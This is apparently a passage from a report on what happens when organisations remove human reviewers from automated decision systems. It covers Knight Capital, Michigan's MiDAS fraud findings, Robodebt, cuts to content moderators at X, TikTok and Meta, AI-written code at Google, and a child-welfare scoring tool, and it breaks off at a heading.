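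Knight's staff had less time to act than a market maker on the trading floor. A market maker who runs an opening auction can delay it while deciding on a price, because no trade happens until the auction does. Knight's staff had to intervene in a process that was already making about 1,500 trades a second. An organisation may describe both arrangements as human oversight, but the same number of people can provide very different protection in each.

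Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery exercise after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. After the 2012 failure, it paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

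### When the exchange itself stops

When NYSE suspended trading on 8 July 2015, its floor traders stopped working, and the average spread on the smallest NYSE-listed companies rose from 41.9 to 63.2 basis points, according to the SEC. On a $100 share, that is a rise from about 42 cents to 63 cents. Someone could easily cite this as evidence that floor traders keep spreads narrow, but an outage may not be a good test of dependence on people, because it stops the exchange's automated trading too.

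But the exchange's computers had stopped as well, so the wider spreads reflect the loss of a whole marketplace, including its software and the orders waiting there. No one can tell how much of the increase was due to the absence of people. The result also depends on what other exchanges can do. The SEC (2016) found that total trading in NYSE-listed stocks that day was well within its usual range, because other exchanges took on much of the business.

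The closures for Hurricane Sandy and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also cannot show what floor traders contributed, because all trading on the exchange stopped.

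## Benefit fraud decisions made without caseworkers

Mistakes in benefit fraud cases are easier to count than mistakes in share prices because the law defines fraud and an agency can reopen its files. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to reopen a large number of files after a computer system called MiDAS decided fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, many of them without a caseworker.

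Michigan's unemployment agency removed the caseworkers by choice. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim of the new system was to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The agency also changed its forms and data systems, so comparing the years before and after the launch would not isolate the caseworkers' contribution. The best evidence comes from later reviews of individual cases.

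### How silence became fraud

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed fixed rules, known as logic trees, which the agency supplied.

When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the system recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not lied on purpose. The software had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

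The system then billed claimants for the benefits plus a penalty, which was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and, if they did not pay, began intercepting their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

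Caseworkers had been more hesitant. Before the launch, the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered such findings too punitive. Their caution may have let real fraud through. Carr notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that state auditors thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. But the same caution protected people who had made honest mistakes.

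CSG recommended having an examiner review each decision MiDAS suggested, rather than fully automating the process. It also wanted the questionnaire to explain the accusation more clearly, but the agency's new form dropped the facts behind the accusation and the warning that not responding would count as fraud.

### An honest claim after wage averaging

Many employers reported wages only by the quarter, while the agency paid benefits by the week. To compare the two, MiDAS could divide a quarter's wages evenly among its weeks.

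A hypothetical claimant earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims $300 a week for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Her employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, and MiDAS divides this by 13 to get $600 a week.

| | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 13 | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned | $1,300 a week | $0 | $7,800 |
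| Wages after averaging | $600 a week | $600 a week | $7,800 |
| Benefits she received | $0 | $300 a week | $2,100 |

If earning $600 a week disqualifies a claimant from any benefit, she appears to have hidden her wages for seven weeks and collected $2,100 she was not entitled to. The questionnaire goes to an online account that she stopped checking when she found work. Her failure to answer counts as proof of intent, and she owes the $2,100 plus an $8,400 penalty, or $10,500 in total.

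Averaging a quarter's earnings would do little harm to someone with steady earnings, but people claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have stopped. The average then gives the wrong wage for every week of the quarter, even though the total is right. A caseworker could have looked up the date of the layoff or asked the employer for weekly figures. CSG had recommended averaging only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information.

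The averaging is visible in the case of Khadija Cole, another plaintiff. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. (Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the method but does not establish that she was innocent.)

### Which findings the 93% covers

The best-known error rate comes from a 2016 review by the agency and the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), they reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud.

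The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It published the final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The overall rate in the last row is from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

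| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, 2016 review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator, final | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

Writers often apply the 93% figure to all the findings. In *Automated Stategraft*, for example, Kohl gives it as the error rate for more than 60,000 findings, which would mean that about 58,000 were wrong, but the agency reversed only about 44,000. The figure is too high even for the cases that the computer decided alone. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the final 40,195 and their results stood, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

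A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. When a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers were often slow to supply them, so some people who had hidden their wages probably had their findings reversed. The reviews covered only people the agency had accused, so they cannot show how much fraud MiDAS missed.

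### What staff involvement was worth

The error rate was 85% without investigators and 44% with them, but the difference may not be due to the investigators alone. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and the agency did not explain why it referred some to an investigator. If the computer closed the cases in which claimants stayed silent, while investigators received those with more evidence, the investigators' group may have contained more real fraud from the start. If investigators instead received the most doubtful accusations, the comparison understates how much they reduced errors.

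The label "staff involvement" is also unreliable. An employee opened three fraud cases against the plaintiff Kristen Mendyk, but the decisions are marked "batch", the entry for an automated step. The system closed each case seconds after it began awaiting a decision, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings.

Even when employees made the decisions, they used the same logic trees as the software. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside almost every step. The post office returned the first finding against her as undeliverable, and she later gave the agency a new address by phone. The agency didn't resend the questionnaire, and about two weeks after the call it issued another fraud finding. She won her appeal in 2017.

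A reviewer who has to apply the system's rule to the system's data will mostly repeat its errors, so review removes almost none of them on balance. CSG's proposal would have given examiners more authority, but they would have needed a manager's approval whenever they disagreed with the system. That would have given busy examiners a reason to agree.

The agency's May 2017 figures give some idea of what a fuller review added. Of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, 72% concerned averaged wages. In another 15%, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% they considered information that arrived after the original decision. These last two kinds of ordinary casework account for almost a quarter of the reversals.

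The wage cases are harder to interpret, because the Department of Labor disallowed the practice only after the agency had used it. They make up about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points. Many employees therefore followed instructions correctly but reached findings that the agency later counted as wrong. Reading each file more carefully would not have prevented those errors unless staff could also reject an averaged wage as evidence. The agency published no similar breakdown for the cases the computer decided alone.

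### Why the errors lasted 22 months

Few claimants challenged the findings in time. Appeals, which are normally one source of error data, resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. MiDAS examined claims from as far back as 2007, and many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts people no longer used. Michigan Public (2015) reported that some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or wages. By then the 30-day limit for appeals had usually passed.

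Appealing on time did not always stop Michigan's unemployment agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman promptly protested a bill for $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015 and didn't cancel its finding against him until September. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud cases they heard.

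A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that in April 2014 a judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for a fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had correctly reported that he quit his job. In another case, a claimant had faxed in his form, but MiDAS could not read documents scanned into the agency's filing system, which a caseworker could have opened. The agency continued making automated decisions for more than 15 months after the April ruling.

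The usual signs of success were improving. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold after the launch. Michigan Public's *State review* found that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million at the time of the 2016 review, and the legislature used $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Wrongful findings raised both figures. The money gave the state a reason not to look closely, although this does not prove that officials kept the system running for the money.

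People inside the agency also objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automated decisions around August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Employees did eventually help stop the automated decisions, but only after noticing a pattern across many cases. The next month, Moffet-Massey still argued with federal officials over whether the rules had ever forbidden automated fraud decisions.

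### What the law and the settlements changed

In a federal settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed to match wages to particular weeks, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A separate state law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified.

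In December 2017 Michigan's governor signed eight more laws. According to Metro Times' *Governor Rick Snyder approves unemployment reforms after false fraud fiasco* (2017), they cut the penalty to 100% of the amount for a first offence and 150% for later ones, and required the agency to reconsider a decision if evidence showed it had gone to a bad address. The lower penalties reduce the cost of each wrongful finding, and the address rule reopens some cases that the 30-day limit would have closed.

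The laws did not compensate anyone. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million, but people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could sue the state for damages. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, as the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports. Carr estimates that it covered about 3,000 people. The agency had wrongly accused roughly 40,000, but most were not covered because the settlement was limited to people who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, as Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains.

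### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. It took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights for which the government paid them benefits. Previously, when tax records didn't match the income a recipient had reported, staff investigated and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, often by finding payslips that were several years old. If they did not, the government could use the average to calculate a debt. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

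The fault lay partly in the rule. The law based each payment on income in a particular fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. An employee who checked the calculation would have found the arithmetic correct, but the average still could not lawfully prove a debt. Reviewers could have asked for payslips or objected to the method. The Commission found that government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began.

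This also affects how to count the errors. Charette wrote in 2018 that more than 20% of recipients had received a notice by mistake or one that greatly overstated their debt, while the government insisted the system was working as intended. In late 2019 the government accepted that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. Every debt based only on an average was then invalid, including those an earlier check would have passed as correct.

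## Planned replacement of moderators and editors, 2016 to 2026

Michigan's unemployment agency planned its move to automated decisions, but 22 months of errors still followed. Several technology companies have also chosen to replace moderators and editors since 2016. A company that plans the change can test the software first and keep people where it performs badly, so errors should rise less than they did on YouTube in the spring of 2020. That prediction is hard to check because the companies produce most of the figures and often change their rules at the same time as they replace people.

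### Facebook Trending and MSN

In 2016 critics accused the editors of Trending, Facebook's list of popular news topics, of filtering out conservative stories. On Friday 26 August, Facebook laid off the 26 people who ran the list, 19 curators and seven copyeditors, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*. From Sunday evening to Monday morning, Trending promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story gained 200,000 likes, and Facebook apologised that Monday, according to The Washington Times (2016).

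Even then, Facebook kept some people to weed out Trending topics that were not news events, such as #lunch, according to Fortune (2016). Either they were no longer responsible for checking whether stories were true, or they failed to do so. The Washington Post then began recording every hour what Trending showed, but it started after the editors had left, so it could not compare the algorithm's error rate with theirs. A later article in Fortune (2016) reports that Trending also promoted a story from a 9/11 hoax site.

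In 2020, Microsoft decided to replace the editors of its news site MSN with software. A week after the Guardian revealed the plan, the software illustrated a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall and racism with a photograph of her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*. Former staff had warned of such mistakes, and Microsoft replaced the picture once it learned of the error, The Hill reports.

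In both cases an embarrassing error appeared within days, much as wrongful removals did in 2020, but two errors are too few to estimate an error rate. Human editors also publish false stories and confuse people in photographs, and journalists were watching closely for mistakes because the companies had just replaced their editors.

### Twitter after its change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022 and cut its staff heavily. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later legally required X to provide staffing figures, which appear in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. X had cut its trust and safety staff by a third worldwide and the moderators it employed directly by more than half. It had also cut its safety engineers, who work on the automated side of moderation, by 80%.

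X took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer for hateful direct messages, according to AAP. Information Age reports that some users waited up to 28 hours and that X had no full-time staff dedicated to hateful conduct. Response times don't show whether X's decisions were right, though slower responses do leave hateful posts up for longer.

Reinstated accounts may also have contributed to the delays. X restored more than 6,100 Australian accounts that Twitter had banned, nearly 200 of them for hateful conduct. If those users and others like them posted more abuse, reports would have increased and responses would have slowed even with a full staff. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, blamed the combination of staff cuts and reinstatements for making the platform less safe. The response times do not show how much each contributed to the delays.

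*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of how the content changed, has the same difficulty. It examined 4.7 million English-language posts from the start of 2022 to 9 June 2023, using a list of hateful terms to help find hate speech. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after Musk's purchase than in the preceding months, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic slurs became more common. Musk had promised to defeat spam bots, but the researchers found no reduction in activity by inauthentic accounts, and possibly an increase.

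The long study period makes it unlikely that the result was a brief reaction to the sale. The choice of terms is more contentious. Science Media Centre Spain notes that another team, which got a different result, attributed the difference to the word "retarded". Hickey and colleagues had the word on their list, but the other team did not count it as hate speech against a minority. If an insult becomes more common, a study that counts it will find more hate speech whether or not moderation has changed.

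The study is weak evidence about the effect of losing reviewers. The rise began just before Musk took over, so the dismissals cannot have started it. Musk also promised freer speech, restored banned accounts and disbanded X's volunteer safety council, and the users who stayed or joined may have differed from those who left. The researchers did not compare X with another platform, and according to The Independent, they said they could not draw firm conclusions about cause and effect. Having fewer moderators probably made it easier for hateful posts to stay up, but the study doesn't show how much of the 50% rise this explains.

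### TikTok in Berlin, London and elsewhere

TikTok has replaced moderators in stages. It laid off trust and safety staff at its German head office in Berlin, and in August 2025 it announced cuts in London that put more than 400 jobs at risk. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, called the London cuts union-busting. It warned they would effectively end content moderation in the city, while TikTok said most of the affected staff were not front-line moderators, according to The Independent. Both claims could be true, since trust and safety staff also do other work that moderation depends on.

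Software was only part of the replacement for TikTok's London moderators. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 7 November 2025, Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, wrote that the changes would speed up and improve moderation "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". If contractors or staff in another country take over a London moderator's cases, people still review them, and a change in errors may reflect the new reviewers' training or local knowledge.

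Law referred to evidence that the plan would make users safer, but the committee complained that TikTok shared neither the data nor its risk assessment (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation*, 2025). The company replied that it already published quarterly statistics. In a second letter, TikTok (2026) gave the committee the figures below. The last three rows refer to the misinformation videos.

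| TikTok videos | October to December 2024 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed for any reason | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Violations as a share of published videos | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Removed as misinformation | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed before anyone reported them | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone viewed them | 80.1% | 93% |

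TikTok removed more than twice as many misinformation videos as before, yet the number it removed only after someone had watched them fell from about 258,000 to 196,000. The software was evidently catching many videos before anyone watched them.

But the percentages cover only videos that TikTok removed. Suppose a platform's software removes 900 harmful videos before anyone sees them, and its reviewers remove another 100 after people have started watching. The platform can report that it removed 90% before anyone saw them. If the reviewers leave and 80 of their 100 videos stay up, that figure rises to 98% (900 of 920). If the software also wrongly removes 200 harmless videos before anyone watches them, the figure rises slightly further. This measure of speed can therefore improve because reviewers have left, even when more harmful videos stay up and more harmless ones are removed.

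The fall in violations from 0.7% to 0.5% of published videos is also ambiguous. If that share counts only violations TikTok found, either users broke the rules less often or TikTok missed more violations. Law's letter did not include a reversal rate or an estimate of harmful videos left up, either of which would have helped explain the fall.

In any case, the comparison is a poor test of the London cuts because TikTok was still calling them "proposed" in November, so the staff cannot all have left before the middle of the quarter. More cuts followed in 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports redundancies in Singapore and, citing other media, in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reports that TikTok and Meta laid off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain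 and moved some of the work elsewhere. TikTok also decided to close its Nashville office in October, cutting 250 jobs, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026).

TikTok points out that software already does most of its moderation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that automation accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves up to 5.6 million removals in three months that were not automated. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. As with Facebook's proactive rate, a high automated share does not show that the remaining cases are unimportant.

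### Meta gives the reviewers' cases to language models

In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years but would keep people for reports to the police and other high-risk decisions, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The Financial Times found that large language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, as summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta aimed to raise this share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026.

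In TSPA's example, older software removed the posts it rated most likely to break the rules and sent the doubtful ones to people. Meta is now sending many of those doubtful posts to a second automated system. This is a larger change than moving the threshold for automatic removal, because it automates the judgements that reviewers were there to make.

The case for replacing human moderators is much stronger than it was in 2020. Older classifiers struggled with satire and changing slang. Language models should handle nuance better and cover more languages, as Meta argues in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A model that can read the whole post and the written rule is more likely to distinguish a post that encourages self-harm from one that asks for help.

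Human review also has costs that error rates do not measure. Ouazar's job involved watching terrorism, rape and the sexual exploitation of children. Automation can spare people much of this, and Meta says AI is particularly well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to Social Media Today. Human reviewers also make mistakes. They wrongly removed the Punjabi interview about the RSS and twice left up the Holocaust denial meme. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026), the blogger Nick Heer argues that people and AI both moderate badly in some ways, and blames Meta for building platforms too large for either to manage well.

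Meta's main evidence comes from internal tests. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company's newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on posts and found 10% more real violations. If reviewers correctly removed 900 posts and wrongly removed 100, a system with these results would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. Changing how readily a system removes posts would not normally improve both figures, so the models probably distinguish harmful posts from innocent ones better than the reviewers in the test did.

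### What a 13% improvement can hide

The average error rate can still fall when decisions get much worse for some users. Suppose four-fifths of decisions concern posts in English and reviewers get 10% wrong in every language. If a model replaced them and got 7% wrong in English and 15.5% wrong in other languages, the overall error rate would fall by 13%, to 8.7%, but speakers of other languages would face 55% more errors.

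Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Meta's figures suggest that performance also varies by subject. In March it reported over 60% fewer mistakes on adult sexual solicitation, far more than the 13% average it gave in November. The two tests may have used different methods, but if they were comparable, the models must have done worse on some other policies.

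It is also unclear how Meta decided that a model or a reviewer had made a mistake. Heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions. If the test used similar decisions as the correct answers, a model could score well by copying the appeal reviewers, including their misreadings of the rules. Meta has told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and results for one model may not hold for another. Some employees complained that Meta lacked adequate performance measures, but Meta rejects the criticism.

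A model that makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers may still benefit from their help. Suppose reviewers get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the model gets 87 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same post only about nine times. Meta could accept the model's decision when the reviewer agreed and ask another person about the roughly 170 posts where they disagreed. This would avoid most of the errors, but a reviewer would still have to check every post. The mistakes probably overlap much more than this because the model learned from reviewers, which would make the reviewers less useful. For outsiders to know how much Meta loses by dismissing reviewers, Meta would have to publish how often they catch the model's errors, not just which of the two does better alone.

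### More account bans, fewer people to ask

A staff member told the Guardian that Meta's moderation now depends on "skeleton teams", some of which have lost half or two-thirds of their people. Others said users were now less able to get mistakes corrected. Even with contacts inside the company, one employee found it hard to reach someone who could help with a complicated case.

The outside monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 rate. The increase is consistent with what the employees described, but it is too large to attribute to the loss of reviewers without knowing how the group collects its cases. More people may have learned that they could report takedowns to the group,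 and the count does not show how many takedowns were wrongful. Meta denies political bias and says users can appeal.

A comparison over several years would also have to allow for Meta's change of policy in January 2025. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Zuckerberg's announcement that automated filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would require much higher confidence before removing posts. That change alone should reduce wrongful removals and leave more harmful posts up. If Meta removed fewer innocent posts in 2026 than in 2024, better models might account for little of the drop. YouTube's decision to remove more videos in March 2020 should have had the opposite effect, increasing wrongful removals and leaving fewer harmful videos up, whether or not its models had changed.

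### What outside data could settle

The European Union's Digital Services Act may let outsiders separate these effects. It requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation for each official EU language. They must also report how many people moderate in each language and how many user complaints led them to reverse a decision.

With consistent figures, a researcher could use difference-in-differences to compare a language whose moderators TikTok cut, perhaps German, with one whose moderators it kept. A new model introduced everywhere at once would affect both languages, so the difference between them would better reflect the effect of cutting moderators. The test would still be imperfect, since TikTok may have cut German moderators first because its software was good at German. The staffing figures would also need to include contractors who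 took over the work. The error rates would have to come from random samples of posts removed and posts left up, not from successful appeals, which disappeared from Instagram's figures when it stopped hearing appeals in 2020.

Independent moderators could test Meta's claim directly by judging a random sample of decisions by the model and by reviewers, without knowing who made each one. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and the model 8.7%, about 7,900 decisions from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Each language would need its own sample of that size. This would be a modest amount of work for Meta, since Facebook was already collecting about 1,000 labels a day for each group of policies in 2020. The independent moderators would need to know the language and local politics well, and some disagreements among them would have no clear answer.

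## Why organisations underestimated how much people were correcting

Facebook did not expect users to notice when it sent its contract reviewers home in March 2020, and Commonwealth Bank cut 45 jobs that it later admitted were not redundant. Such misjudgements are easy to make because reviewers who handle a small share of a system's cases can still prevent a large share of its errors.

### How 5% of decisions can hide almost half the errors

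Suppose a system makes a million decisions and people review 5% of them, or 50,000. These are the hard cases, and the machine's answer is wrong in 30% of them. The reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, but they also change 2% of the machine's correct answers to wrong ones. In the other 950,000 cases, the machine acts alone and is wrong 1% of the time. If the reviewers leave, the machine's answer stands in every case.

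| | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 50,000 hard cases | 3,700 | 15,000 |
| Errors in the other 950,000 cases | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| All errors | 13,200 | 24,500 |
| Share of decisions that are right | 98.68% | 97.55% |

The difference of 11,300 errors is the reviewers' net correction. In general, it is

*R* × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*]

where *R* is the number of reviewed cases, *e* is the machine's error rate in those cases, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *s* is the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. Here that gives 50,000 × (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.02), or 11,300.

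A manager could truthfully call this system 95% automated and more than 98% accurate. If she assumed the reviewed cases were like the others, she would apply the overall error rate of 1.32% to those 50,000 cases and expect dismissing the reviewers to add at most 660 errors, when it would actually add 17 times as many.

The result depends heavily on *e*. If the machine were wrong in only 5% of the reviewed cases, the same reviewers would prevent 1,050 errors instead of 11,300. To work out how much it depends on reviewers, an organisation therefore needs to know both how many cases they review and how often the machine would have been wrong on those cases. The usual automation figures leave out that error rate.

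### What a 95% detection rate leaves out

In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 89% to 95%, according to Rosen. The rate shows only who found a post first, so a rate of 95% does not mean that people did only 5% of the work. It also leaves out false alarms, because a post that a reviewer clears is not counted.

Suppose software flags 2,000 posts. Reviewers clear 1,050 of them and remove the other 950, along with 50 more that users reported. The proactive rate is 95% (950 of 1,000), even though more than half of the software's flags were wrong.

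YouTube has said that its reviewers clear millions of machine-flagged videos each quarter, which gives a rough idea of how large the missing number can be. "Millions" means at least two million, and YouTube removed about nine million videos in the second quarter of 2019. Even if software had flagged all nine million, about 18% of its flags (2 million of 11 million) would have been false alarms. The share could be much higher, since people flagged some of the removed videos. This estimate does not apply to Facebook, which used different software and removed some hate speech without review.

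Accuracy figures can similarly mislead if an organisation measures them while people are still correcting the machine. In the example above, an auditor who sampled finished decisions would find that 98.68% were right, and might credit the machine. To find the machine's own accuracy of 97.55%, the auditor would have to compare its original answers with the correct ones. Even that figure would partly reflect reviewers' work, because their past decisions helped to train the machine. YouTube did allow for its software's lower accuracy in 2020, by assigning extra resources to appeals before the number of appeals rose.

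### Who finishes the code at Google

Software companies now publish a similar figure for programming. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code, but the 75% figure doesn't measure how much of it they change.

Google DeepMind has released figures on how much its AI still relies on people when changing code. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI was completing 91.3% of the lab's internal code changes, but only 11.9% of proposed changes counted as fully autonomous. A change could count as autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, so some of the 11.9% may also have needed a little help. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October that about 88% of changes still needed a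 human to steer or contribute.

In terms of the formula, the 88% is a guide to how many changes involve people, not to how often the model's own attempt was wrong. A developer who tells a model what to build next, or who adds a part that nobody asked the model to write, is not correcting a mistake. The figure does show that saying AI wrote a piece of code can be very different from saying AI could have written it alone.

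Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that October, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish and concluded that people remained involved even as AI automated some components. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both could be right if AI speeds up particular tasks while people still connect them, but "major factor" is hard to reconcile with "no significant acceleration" unless a lot changed in the autumn.

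More automation can also increase the number of cases that need a person. If AI doubles the number of code changes and 88% of them still need someone, people have to handle 76% more changes than when they worked on all of them. A manager who watched the share of code written by AI would not see this problem coming. In 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, one Google employee described something similar, listing delays in human review among the new bottlenecks now that AI produces code so quickly, though this is only one person's account.

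### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers can also hide a machine's faults by working around them. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scored calls to its child-maltreatment hotline from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether a child would later be the subject of another call or be placed outside the home. Screeners saw the score and decided whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of placement was high enough, the tool marked an investigation as "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

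Some of the scores were wrong because the software that fetched families' records sometimes returned a zero instead of the real value. The county discovered this only some time after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether the screeners had treated wrong scores differently from right ones.

Screeners had been correcting the tool's errors, especially when it understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the rest. The recalculated score is itself only a prediction, but the visits suggest that the screeners had noticed families who did need help, and had not merely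 reproduced what a working tool would have told them.

The screeners were less effective against false alarms. They investigated 66% of all "mandatory" flags and 57% of those that the tool displayed by mistake, a modest difference in the right direction. Some of the mistakenly flagged families may have needed an investigation for reasons that the score did not cover.

Managers were unlikely to notice any of this from the totals. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigated as many as its staff could handle. Its records held the displayed scores and the screeners' decisions, so someone could have counted the disagreements. But a disagreement might be a correction or a mistake, and the researchers could tell which only by recalculating the scores. An organisation that logs overrides but never checks which were right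 has the same difficulty.

Fogliato and colleagues could not test why the screeners did so well but suggested several reasons. The screeners heard the calls themselves and could open the original records, which still held the correct history. They were free to disagree with the tool, and they had learned to make these decisions before it existed. The researchers left open whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed the data behind them, screeners might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the records.

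### Bainbridge's ironies

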